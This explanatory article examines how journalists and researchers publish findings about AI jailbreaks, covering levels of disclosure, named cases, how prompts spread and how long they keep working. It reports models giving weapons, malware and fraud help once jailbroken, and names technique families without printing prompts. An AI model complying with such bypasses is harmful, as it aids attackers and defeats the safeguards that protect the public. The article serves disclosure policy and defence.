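# Reporting AI jailbreaks without spreading them: publication norms for journalists and researchers

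## What is a working jailbreak, and what can a report about one reveal?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past the safeguards meant to stop it from giving harmful help. Company testers, academics, government institutes and hobbyists all look for jailbreaks, and many of their finds reach the public through news stories, blog posts and research papers. Whoever publishes one has to choose how much to print, from the fact that it exists to the exact words, which a reader could copy. Newsrooms face a similar choice when they cover suicides and mass shootings, as do security researchers when they find a software flaw. Writers on AI have had only a few years to work out rules for this, compared with decades for those two groups.

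Definitions of "jailbreak" vary. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers changes to the model itself as well as prompts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, use the word only for prompts. The narrower sense suits a discussion of publishing because a prompt is text that an article can reproduce. A working jailbreak is one that still succeeds on at least one available model when the report about it appears.

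### Safeguards, and what a jailbreak does to them

Model makers combine several kinds of safeguard because any one of them sometimes fails. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a public post about one of the Claude models, describes three. Before release, the company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. During a conversation, smaller AI systems called classifiers check the user's requests and the model's answers, and block whatever they classify as harmful. Afterwards, the company monitors its records for patterns of misuse and can cut off the users responsible.

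A jailbreak is a prompt that makes one or more of these layers fail to react. It may get past the model's training but still have its answer blocked by a classifier, or it may get past both and leave evidence that the company can find later. A headline about a researcher who "broke the safeguards" can therefore describe very different events.

A model can have abilities that its safeguards block. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable 5.1, which is for general use, has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A jailbreak of Fable 5.1 would expose abilities the model already had, not give it new ones.

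Jailbreaks vary in how much they unlock. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only those probably harmless requests. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few harmful things, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a wide range of them. That range matters most when doing harm takes several steps and the attacker needs help with each.

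There is no agreed definition of how broadly a jailbreak must work to count as "universal". Anthropic counts any prompt that unlocks one whole class of harmful behaviour. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, separates jailbreaks that work across one field, such as hacking, from those that work across several. Testers for the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined. For some kinds of request, however, the institute measured a 40-fold difference in the expert effort required between two models released six months apart.

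### Hosted models and open-weight models

Most people use AI models that a company hosts. Every request goes to computers the company controls, so a change made there once applies to everybody. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which led to the model's temporary suspension. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Users didn't have to install anything, but the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding work.

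Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine its answers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a company cannot reverse such a release, though it can open a closed model later. Websites that offer the files can take them down, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual users, but this does not remove copies already on other people's machines. The maker can publish a safer version and hope that people switch to it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research aims, adds that the safeguards on released weights are relatively easy to remove.

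A jailbreak of an open-weight model will keep working on old copies for as long as anyone has them, so no fix will make it safe to print. Someone with enough skill doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can retrain the model until it stops refusing. But retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, as Tse and colleagues note, and most users have neither. The published prompt therefore matters most to people who can copy a paragraph but could not retrain a model. Attackers may also be able to use an open-weight model, where nobody is monitoring them, to look for weaknesses in similar closed models.

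### The levels of detail

An invented case shows what a report can reveal. A freelance tester finds a prompt that makes two chatbots write letters that pretend to be from the recipient's bank, which both should refuse to do. One chatbot, Tamarisk, is a hosted model, and the other, Osier, is open-weight. The tester takes the finding to a newspaper reporter, who could publish any of the following.

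| Level of detail | What the report reveals | The newspaper's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence | That a jailbreak exists | "A tester got popular chatbots to write bank scams." |
| 2. Scope | Which models it affects and how often it works | "It worked in 31 of 50 tries on Tamarisk and 44 of 50 on Osier." |
| 3. Family | The general type of technique | The article gives the name that researchers use for this type of trick, and stops there. |
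| 4. Method | A description good enough to reproduce it | The article retells the tester's steps in order, and a patient reader could rebuild the prompt. |
| 5. Exact text | The prompt itself | The article prints the prompt, or a screenshot in which readers can make it out. |

Level 1 gives very little to attackers or anyone else. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after the model's launch and that Anthropic said it was not a real one. A reader who has only the announcement and the denial cannot tell who is right.

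The success rate at level 2 depends on how many tries the tester made and on who decided what counted as a success. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran known jailbreaks against eight open-weight models and found that the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. They published an overall grade for each model but withheld each model's results for particular types of harm, because their automated judge still made too many errors for them to state a proper margin of error.

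The same benchmark stops at level 3. It names broad categories of attack but withholds the specific attacks, prompts and code, which authorised reviewers can see under controlled conditions. Maple and colleagues suggest deciding where to stop by asking whether the information merely documents a weakness or materially cuts the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. By that test, the step from level 3 to level 4 is larger than the step from level 4 to level 5, which goes from a recipe that takes some skill to text that takes none. CNAS likewise treats an openly published technique and an openly published prompt as different degrees of spread.

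The size of these steps depends on the reader. According to CNAS, expert testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A printed prompt would save a team that skilled perhaps an afternoon, but an amateur scammer may be unable to get a jailbreak without it.

This kind of danger is called an information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of his types fit the levels well. Specific data can be hazardous, and this includes both the exact prompt and a full account of the method. A general idea, as at level 3, can be hazardous without any specifics because a capable person may fill in the rest. Bostrom also described attention hazards,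 where a writer reveals nothing new but points to the most promising place to look. The newspaper's level 2 sentence does a little of this, since scammers can learn from it that jailbreaks work more often on Osier than on Tamarisk.

So no level is free of risk, though Bostrom was cataloguing such harms and did not try to measure how common or serious they are. He also did not think silence was always safer. He observed that clumsy efforts to suppress a subject often backfire, because secrecy leads people to think there is something worth having. An article that draws a lot of attention to what it is withholding could have the same effect.

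### The harmful answer is a separate item

Everything in the table concerns how the jailbreak was done. A report can also reveal what it produced, which here is the fake bank letter that Tamarisk wrote. The newspaper could print either the letter or the prompt without the other. If the company blocks the prompt next week, it will no longer work on Tamarisk, but a good scam letter on the newspaper's website will work as well as before.

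The danger in an answer depends on its uplift, meaning what a person can do with the model's help beyond what other available tools allow. Researchers can measure this by giving one group the model and another group only the internet. In one such study, the UK AI Security Institute found that people without a scientific background who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with the internet-only group (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9). Uplift also changes as the alternatives change. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that was the first tool to find the flaw would have given an attacker a lot of uplift, but the same output today would give none because every security scanner detects the flaw.

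A fluent answer may also be wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained models to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as mathematics, where the right answers are known, and then jailbroke them. The jailbreaks got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that the strongest models now lose little of their ability when jailbroken. But a reporter still cannot assume that an alarming answer is correct, and may need an expert to check a technical one.

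Bank scams are a fairly mild example. For more serious subjects, Maple and colleagues asked what the worst realistic harm would be, whether the content has any lawful use, and whether attackers lack information or lack materials. If they lack information, the model's answer may well be more dangerous to print than the prompt that produced it.

### Who has a stake

The tester wants credit for finding the flaw, wants it fixed, and would prefer not to get into trouble, which is a real risk. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes AI tools whose terms of service forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and developers who have told researchers to redact parts of their findings. Tamarisk's maker wants the exact prompt, privately and soon. It also has a commercial reason to want the problem to look small, which is one reason the newspaper cannot simply take its word.

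The reporter has to show that the story is true, and the easiest proof is a screenshot of the prompt. Readers want to know whether the chatbot they or their children use is as safe as its maker says. Few of them have any use for the prompt, but it is almost the only part of the article that a would-be scammer can use.

Regulators may need level 5, but they can receive the text in confidence, as the company can, so a newspaper doesn't need to print it for them. CNAS wants US government agencies to take in reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on other companies' models and judge how severe they are, none of which they could do from a headline. The public has no confidential channel, so scammers can also read whatever a newspaper prints.

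Detail helps other people verify and fix a flaw. An outside researcher with the exact prompt can rerun the test and catch an exaggeration, and developers, as Bengio and colleagues explain, need specific examples of a failure before they can train a model against it. But the same detail helps people exploit the flaw, on Tamarisk until its maker responds and on existing copies of Osier indefinitely. Researchers disagree about how much to share. JailbreakBench, an earlier benchmark, requires submitted jailbreaks to be open so that others can reproduce the results, whereas Maple and colleagues share theirs only with approved reviewers. They also treated each decision to publish as irreversible. The same applies to the newspaper, which can still print the prompt next month if it waits but cannot take it back after printing it.

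## How have reporters and researchers handled real cases?

In April 2023, Fortune ran a Bloomberg story about people who jailbreak chatbots for fun, *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023). Rachel Metz interviewed Alex Albert, a 22-year-old student who collected jailbreaks from online forums, wrote others himself, and posted them on a website where visitors voted on how well each one worked. The story named the website, described two of the prompts (one by name), and quoted part of ChatGPT's answer to a question about picking locks. The descriptions are at about level 3 (the general type of technique), but a reader could get the exact text (level 5) from the website within a minute or so.

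OpenAI did not seem to mind. A spokesperson told Metz that the company encourages people to push the limits of its models, but it may warn, suspend or ban users who keep sending prompts that break its rules. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had recently shared one of Albert's posts and written that the company was thinking about paying people who report flaws.

This openness was easier to defend in 2023 than it would be now. Instructions for picking a lock are easy to find, and the lock-picking prompt already worked only occasionally on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The other prompt was more worrying because a user had told Albert it could get GPT-4 to explain how to make an incendiary weapon, but the story described that prompt just as freely. Brockman expected the stakes to rise a lot over time.

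### News investigations since 2025

NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) took a much more guarded approach. Reporters tried a single jailbreak on several OpenAI models and asked for help with explosives and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The jailbreak worked 93% of the time on o4-mini and 49% of the time on GPT-5-mini. On two open-weight models, oss-20b and oss-120b, it worked in 243 of 250 tries, or 97.2%. GPT-5, the flagship at the time, refused in all 20 tests, but that sample is small. A model that complied one time in ten would still have about a 12% chance of refusing all 20 requests.

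The results for the smaller models mattered to ordinary users because ChatGPT switched people from GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini once they reached a message limit. When OpenAI released the two open-weight models, it said they resisted jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini on standard tests (Dataconomy, 2025). NBC's figures are roughly consistent with that claim, but only because its jailbreak worked on all three models nearly every time.

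NBC News sent its findings to OpenAI, which had asked for reports of flaws that August. The outlet told readers it was withholding the prompt because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the problem in several of the models. That reason could eventually stop applying to the hosted models, but not to the open-weight ones.

NBC News wrote that researchers and users have publicly documented thousands of jailbreaks, then said in the next sentence that it was withholding the specifics of the one it used. It did not say that its own jailbreak was public. But according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1238*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, the reporters used a "publicly documented" jailbreak. The catalogue lists the NBC article as its only report of the incident, so whoever wrote the summary probably ran the two sentences together. If the prompt had been public, withholding it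 would have protected little, but it would still have been worthwhile, because publishing it would have shown readers which of the thousands of known jailbreaks works on 97% of tries.

The reporters were nearly as careful with the answers as with the prompt. They described each answer in a few words and asked Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, to read ten of oss-120b's answers about biological weapons. Many of the steps looked correct to her, but they seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work together. Without her assessment, the success rates would have made it seem that the models were giving usable plans. The reporters also tried the prompt on the latest Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok models, which all declined the weapons questions, so they could show readers that the weakness was OpenAI's without revealing its details.

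In April 2026 the New York Times published Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, a story in which the chatbots' answers were the main danger. It reported on conversations that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had with leading chatbots. Esvelt shared some of the conversations and kept back others that he thought too dangerous, so he made the first decision about what to withhold, before any editor saw the material. Dance named the chatbots and summarised several answers in a sentence each. At least one of those sentences names the delivery equipment, which readers don't need to know to see that the safeguards failed.

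Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm, according to a summary of the story by the local news site SFist. They also acknowledged continuing risks and promised stronger safeguards. The evidence supports only part of their reply. NBC News described a study that Anthropic commissioned in 2025, in which groups of eight to ten people with no relevant scientific experience had two days to plan how to make or acquire a biological weapon. Neither the group with Claude Opus 4 nor the group with only the internet produced a plan that would clearly have caused mass casualties, but the Claude group had an advantage. The UK AI Security Institute's laboratory protocol study, described in the previous section, also found a difference. It is therefore fair to say that no harm has been proven, but describing the answers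 as public information leaves out the help that a model gives in finding, sorting and explaining it.

The reply also put the newspaper in an awkward position. If the companies were right, Esvelt had little reason to hold anything back, but any text that proved them wrong would be text that nobody should print. A reporter can partly solve this problem by having other specialists look at the material, and SFist notes that other researchers confirmed the kind of answer Esvelt described.

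Esvelt had earlier made his point without publishing anything. Dance recounts that in 2023 Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help with assembling a dangerous pathogen, put the unassembled biological pieces in test tubes, and packed them in a box that a colleague took to a White House meeting on biological risks. Officials got far more convincing evidence than a newspaper reader could, and the instructions stayed private. Private warnings have also had some effect on companies. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its maker, told the Times that the company added safeguards afterwards, though he thought them insufficient.

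The Wall Street Journal avoided most of these difficulties in July 2026 by reporting on a company's records and decisions instead of running its own tests. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarizes the main findings. OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with little education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating that autumn. Hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and some received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities, which the law does not require.

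Readers can understand all of this without seeing a prompt or even an answer. It also includes how many real users had asked, which outside testers cannot measure. But readers can't check an internal decision by rerunning it, so this kind of story depends heavily on what employees tell the reporter.

### Researchers who published and researchers who held back

The argument about withholding AI research started before anyone was jailbreaking chatbots. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, but withheld the largest version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released bigger versions in stages and the full model that November, by which time it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Two researchers at Brown University had already built and released their own copy in August. Withholding the model delayed its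 spread by about six months, and the delay lasted that long only because copying GPT-2 took money, skill and a lot of computing. Someone who roughly understands a jailbreak may need only an afternoon to reproduce it.

In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, were much more open. Cade Metz (2023) wrote in the New York Times that their report showed how anyone could get past the safety measures of the leading chatbots. The researchers told the companies first, then published the method and the code. They reasoned that the technique was simple, that similar ones had already appeared in print and that any dedicated team would eventually have found it.

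That is a good argument about dedicated teams, but it hardly applies to people who could never have written the code and can now download it. Advance warning also gave limited protection, because a company could block the paper's examples before publication but not everything that other people would later make with the code.

Digital Trends' *Researchers just unlocked ChatGPT* (2024) reported in January that a team at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore had also contacted the chatbot providers about its jailbreak findings. The team was to present the work at a security symposium in San Diego the following month.

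Two publications from April 2025 show how widely practice still varied. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon, passes reports of software flaws between the people who find them and the companies that have to fix them. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described each jailbreak briefly, at about level 3, and listed the kinds of harm that could follow. It also credited the two finders and noted that various affected companies had changed their services. In the same month, a security firm posted a working template, which is level 5, and said it was effective against all the major models. The firm sells protection for AI systems, so the post advertised the firm's skill as well as warning the public.

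The "adversarial poetry" study of November 2025 withheld its prompts as too dangerous to share. Withholding prompts protects most when they were hard to write, but the study's title names the family of technique, and for this family the step from level 3 to level 4 is short.

The best-known jailbreak hobbyist, who goes by Pliny the Liberator, usually publishes his jailbreaks. When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, it opened a $500,000 challenge for people who reported new risks. Dataconomy reported that Pliny announced his jailbreak of the models on social media instead of submitting it privately. Because the models were open-weight, a private report could have helped OpenAI only with later models, which weakened the usual case for telling the maker first.

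In July 2026 Pliny broke this habit and withheld a universal jailbreak. The month before, the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak, as Brainstorm's *Fix this code* (2026) recounts. Hobbyists who want to keep using the newest models now have a selfish reason to keep jailbreaks private, whatever they think about the danger to others.

Some finders sell the details. 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Escalating Persona Cookbook" Tactic* is a public summary from a firm that pays outsiders for jailbreaks and gives the full prompts only to its customers. The fee keeps out people who would copy a prompt on a whim, but it also keeps out academics without a budget, and paying it doesn't show why someone wants the text. The firm can also wait a long time before publishing. 0DIN (2026) published one low-severity jailbreak of three Claude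 models 357 days after the date it gives for disclosure.

### When the flaw stays open

Most of these reporters and researchers warned the company before they told the public. There is less agreement about what they should do if the company then fails to fix the problem.

SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes how Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security firm Adversa, found a way to make xAI's chatbot Grok leak its users' private data. xAI received a warning that June, but Grok was still leaking data when the news site Ars Technica reported the flaw in August. Strictly speaking, the attack differed from a jailbreak because its victim was the person using the chatbot, though the same technique had also got past safety rules in Google's Gemini. The difference matters for publication because Grok's users could protect themselves once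 they knew about the flaw, for example by not asking it to summarise unfamiliar web pages. The possible victims of a jailbreak usually aren't in the conversation, so they can do much less with a warning.

The dispute over one of CERT/CC's two jailbreaks has lasted longer. Its finder, Dave Kuszmar, has since written about his work for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, where he calls for companies to slow deployment and be more open, according to a summary by AInauten. He found seven ways past the safeguards of large language models. Two worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked both as resolved after he reported them. By his account in iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report from December, he tried one again with the same prompts a few days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and it still worked. He also complains that Anthropic did not answer his messages.

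This claim rests on Kuszmar's word alone, and there are innocent explanations. A company can fix a flaw in one model and see it return in the next, in which case "resolved" was true when it was written. But if Kuszmar is right, an outline of a working jailbreak has been public for more than nineteen months, under an advisory that implied the problem was fixed. Anyone who has the prompts could probably check in an afternoon, but everyone else has to decide whether to believe the researcher or the company.

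The table compares six of the cases.

| Case | What the public got | What stayed private | Who heard first | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metz in Fortune, April 2023 | Descriptions of two prompts and the name of a site with the full texts | Nothing obvious | No advance warning mentioned | None given |
| Zou and colleagues, July 2023 | Method and code | Very little | The companies | Any dedicated team would have found it |
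| CERT/CC, April 2025 | Names and outlines of two jailbreaks | Exact prompts | The companies | None given |
| NBC News, October 2025 | Success rates by model and brief descriptions of answers | The prompt | OpenAI | Several models still had the flaw |
| Dance in the New York Times, April 2026 | Summaries of chatbot answers | Conversations that Esvelt kept back | Not clear | Too dangerous to share |
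| 0DIN | A summary of the technique | Full prompts | Paying customers get the full text | The details are part of a paid service |

NBC's reason, "not fixed yet," implies that the prompt could be published later, at least if every affected model is hosted, whereas Esvelt's reason, "too dangerous," has no end date. A newsroom that withholds something should probably tell readers which reason applies.

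### The dispute over reproducibility

Scientists publish their methods so that others can repeat the work and catch mistakes. Batalis made this point to NBC News about biology, where the practice also makes sensitive details public. The problem is more direct in jailbreak research, because the method and the dangerous item are often the same paragraph of text. Outsiders cannot check the claim if the finder withholds that text, but anyone can use it if the finder publishes it.

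In the June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5, Pliny posted examples and what he described as the model's internal instructions. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reported Anthropic's response that the examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. The full technical record stayed private, and Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* observes that the outcome of such disputes tends to depend on which institution people believe. Pliny had posted a lot of material, but it did not help because it lacked the evidence a sceptic would need.

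Supporters of open publication can point to cases like this one and Kuszmar's. They can also make the more practical argument that comparing two defences requires trying the same attacks on both, and a newcomer without the right contacts may never get access to a private collection. JailbreakBench's rule of open submissions meets that need, while the MLCommons benchmark gives up some outside checking for the sake of safety.

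The two camps are partly arguing about different claims. One trustworthy outsider with the prompt can confirm that a jailbreak worked at all. To check a success rate, the outsider also needs the list of questions, the versions of the models and the rule for deciding what counted as a success. NBC News reported 243 successes in 250 tries, which is more detail than most stories give, but its article does not include the full list of questions. Checking a claim that the answers were dangerous requires a specialist in the subject more than it requires the prompt. None of these checks requires every reader to have the prompt, and much of the supporting detail would be of little use to an attacker.

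CERT/CC has shown that an outside check can work. In a separate advisory about a ChatGPT jailbreak, its staff reported reproducing the flaw several times in a row, so readers don't have to trust the finder or OpenAI. But somebody has to do the checking and repeat it as the models change. CERT/CC's earlier confirmation that companies had responded to Kuszmar's jailbreak, for instance, doesn't show whether Claude resists it now.

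Printing the prompt does not guarantee a fair test either. The company behind a hosted model can block the prompt the same day or retire the model a few months later. If someone then fails to repeat the result, readers can't tell whether the finder exaggerated or the company fixed the flaw. An open-weight model stays as it was, so anyone can rerun the test years later, but publication also carries a longer risk because the attack keeps working.

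A news story has little reason to print a working prompt if a competent outsider has tried it and the story names that person. The case is more evenly balanced for research, where controlled access can replace open publication only if people outside the finder's circle can get access without much delay or expense.

### What conferences ask of authors

Academic conferences have mostly responded by asking researchers to explain their choices. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, required every 2025 submission to discuss its ethics and its compliance with an open science policy. Under that policy, authors share their data and code by default and must justify withholding any. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, rejects papers submitted without a completed checklist. In the 2025 checklist, NeurIPS encouraged authors to release their code but accepted "no" as an answer,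 and asked what safeguards they had put in place before releasing anything with a high risk of misuse.

Neither conference specified how much detail a paper should publish about a jailbreak. Under rules like these, Zou and colleagues could defend publishing their code, and the poetry team could defend withholding its prompts, provided that each gave reasons the reviewers accepted. This flexibility is sensible because the cases differ so much, but it leaves much of the judgment to reviewers, who are volunteers with many other papers to read. They can ask to see a withheld prompt in confidence, but few will have the time or budget to run it a few hundred times on two dozen models.

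## Do published jailbreaks get used to cause harm?

People with bad intentions do try published jailbreaks, but there seems to be no documented case of serious harm that started with a prompt from a news story or a research paper. For publication to cause harm, the prompt has to spread, someone with bad intentions has to try it, it has to work when they try it, and the answer has to make the harm meaningfully easier to cause. The evidence on spread is good, though much of it is old, and the evidence on how long prompts keep working is fair. Evidence about attackers comes mostly from companies and interviews, and almost nobody has measured how much easier the answers make it to cause harm.

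### How prompts spread

The most detailed figures are from 2023 and cover models that companies have since replaced. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. Of the 803 accounts that shared them, 632 shared only one prompt, but 28 kept improving and reposting jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

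The researchers then grouped prompts with similar wording. About nine in ten of these groups stayed small, reaching an average of two sources, involving two accounts and lasting 42 days. The 11 largest groups averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suspect that people mostly pass on the prompts that work. If so, an effective prompt can circulate for more than half a year.

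Discord users asked each other not to post one group of jailbreak prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Those prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times story from May 2026, Metz and Hsu also describe people hoarding jailbreaks so that companies won't block them. These users evidently believe that companies block a jailbreak sooner once it is public, which is a point in favour of publishing.

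More recent evidence is less complete. *PrompTrend* (2025) tracked jailbreaks across online communities and found that Discord was the first known source for 42.9% of them. Researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, told DW they had seen extremists swapping prompts on the messaging app Telegram.

*LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), a report by the security firm ZeroFox, describes posts on criminal forums. One forum user wrote that cheap jailbreak prompts were on sale through Telegram, and a seller there claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model. Another user posted what he called a complete jailbreak file for Claude Fable 5 a day after the model's release. ZeroFox reported these claims without confirming that any of the jailbreaks worked, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate. Still, prompts clearly do reach people with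 bad intent, often through channels that don't involve journalists.

### Who has tried them, and what happened

Google has given the most direct evidence of attackers using public jailbreaks. In January 2025, its threat intelligence group, which tracks criminals and state-backed hackers, reported a "handful" of cases in which attackers tried publicly known jailbreaks on Gemini, according to Computer Weekly. One state-backed hacker copied public prompts into the chatbot. Google said the attempts failed.

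So attackers do sometimes paste in published jailbreaks, but in this period few did, and it didn't help them much. But Google could count only the attempts it noticed, and successful jailbreaks are probably harder to notice than failed ones. The finding is also nearly two years old. By February 2026 Google was describing underground services that claim to run their own AI model but actually rely on jailbroken commercial ones, so their customers never have to handle a jailbreak prompt.

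Researchers at Cisco Talos, a security research group, studied prompt logs that hackers had accidentally left exposed online, so they could see what attackers typed whether or not an AI company had caught them. They found no sophisticated techniques. These attackers had little need for published jailbreaks, because most got what they wanted with a simple lie about who they were or what the work was for, and one whose model refused switched to an uncensored model that completed the task.

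In the logs, one user with little understanding of programming got a model to build a tool for knocking websites offline. The model began to object only after it had delivered a basic version, and the user then had to argue with it over every repair. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), novices struggled to get further than making the tools, while experienced hackers gained much more. But a moderately skilled hacker stole passwords and source code from 54 systems. All these logs came from people who carelessly exposed them, so they may underrepresent skilled attackers with private jailbreaks.

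Company reports on misuse rarely show whether a published jailbreak contributed. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts that it linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups using ChatGPT to develop malware, but this is not evidence that they used a published jailbreak. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the hacking cases, attackers relied heavily on stolen account keys and automation, and one activist hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, none of the reported misuse involved Fable or Mythos models, despite the jailbreak claims that followed Fable 5's launch. However, Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it cannot describe misuse that it failed to detect.

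In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that the terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Both writers work at organisations that do AI safety research.

The Boko Haram claim comes from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who interviewed 27 former members in north-east Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises her findings. Foreign trainers, some linked to Islamic State, visited camps between 2023 and 2025, brought laptops and taught selected commanders to jailbreak chatbots. One session had around 30 to 50 participants. Trained users could ask the trainers for help when a chatbot refused. Lower-ranking fighters generally had no access.

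Former members described practical gains, including in weapons and tactics. Juelich did not measure how much AI had improved the group's abilities, claim that it had made otherwise impossible attacks possible, or test whether the same methods would work against the newest safeguards. Her interviews are good evidence that an armed group has used jailbreaks, but much weaker evidence that publication helped it, because the members learned from visiting trainers. Publication could still have helped indirectly if the trainers had learned from public forums.

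The Russian claim is harder to trace because several cases fit it. The most likely source is an investigation by the security firm Trend Micro into a Russian speaker who posed as an American veteran online, probably to steal cryptocurrency. According to Security Boulevard's *Jailbroken Gemini AI Model Supercharged Russian-Speaker’s Fraud Campaign* (2026), he worked mostly by hand from 2021 to 2025 and then expanded the operation with a jailbroken Gemini. His case is a rare chance to compare an operation before and after a jailbreak. But he began the jailbreak by giving Gemini a false account of his job, a tactic he could easily have thought of himself.

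In another case, according to the security company Aviatrix, a Russian-speaking hacker started publishing detailed jailbreak guides in March 2026 and by July was selling an attack tool built on jailbroken models. Cyber Security News advises caution about some of the claims made for the tool. Even if they are all true, the same person published the guides and built the tool, so the case doesn't show what readers did with the guides.

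### How long a published prompt keeps working

Shen and colleagues ran the same prompts on three 2023 versions of the model behind ChatGPT. They counted an attempt as successful if the model answered a question that OpenAI's rules barred it from answering.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average prompt from the 11 largest groups | Best prompt from those groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
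| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The prompts worked almost as well in June as in March, but then most of them stopped working. By November, a well-known jailbreak worked less well than no jailbreak. The new version of OpenAI's system refused to add one and one when the question came inside an old jailbreak. OpenAI had apparently trained it to recognise the prompts, whatever the user was asking for.

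Small changes to the wording easily get around that kind of block. They brought the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% back up to 85.7%, and for the most effective prompts a user might need four attempts or fewer to beat the original rate. A few prompts from smaller groups still worked more than 80% of the time without any changes. Maple and colleagues give a related reason for keeping their benchmark's prompts private: developers might train against the known examples without making the model more robust in general.

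In *PrompTrend* (2025), jailbreaks from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, those from Reddit 2.1% and those from the code-sharing site GitHub 1.3%. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 2023 figures because the tests and models differ, but most community prompts evidently failed. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) studied more than two million real conversations in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They found that chatbots' answers had become less toxic over time although users' attacks had not, and they interpret this as a sign of better safeguards.

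A low average can hide a few jailbreaks that still work, though. *Dark LLMs* (2025) tested a jailbreak method posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier and found many leading models still vulnerable. The researchers then built on it to create a universal jailbreak that worked on nearly every model they tested.

Companies can respond quickly if they choose to, as Anthropic did with its new classifier for Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually implement a fix once they know about a jailbreak. Sometimes companies decide that the drawbacks of a fix are too great. Metz and Hsu describe a simple trick that still worked weeks after the security firm LayerX reported it to Anthropic. Blocking it might have stopped some hackers but also kept businesses from testing their own defences. No one seems to have published how long companies typically take to block a prompt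 after it becomes public, so a reporter cannot assume that a fix will arrive within days.

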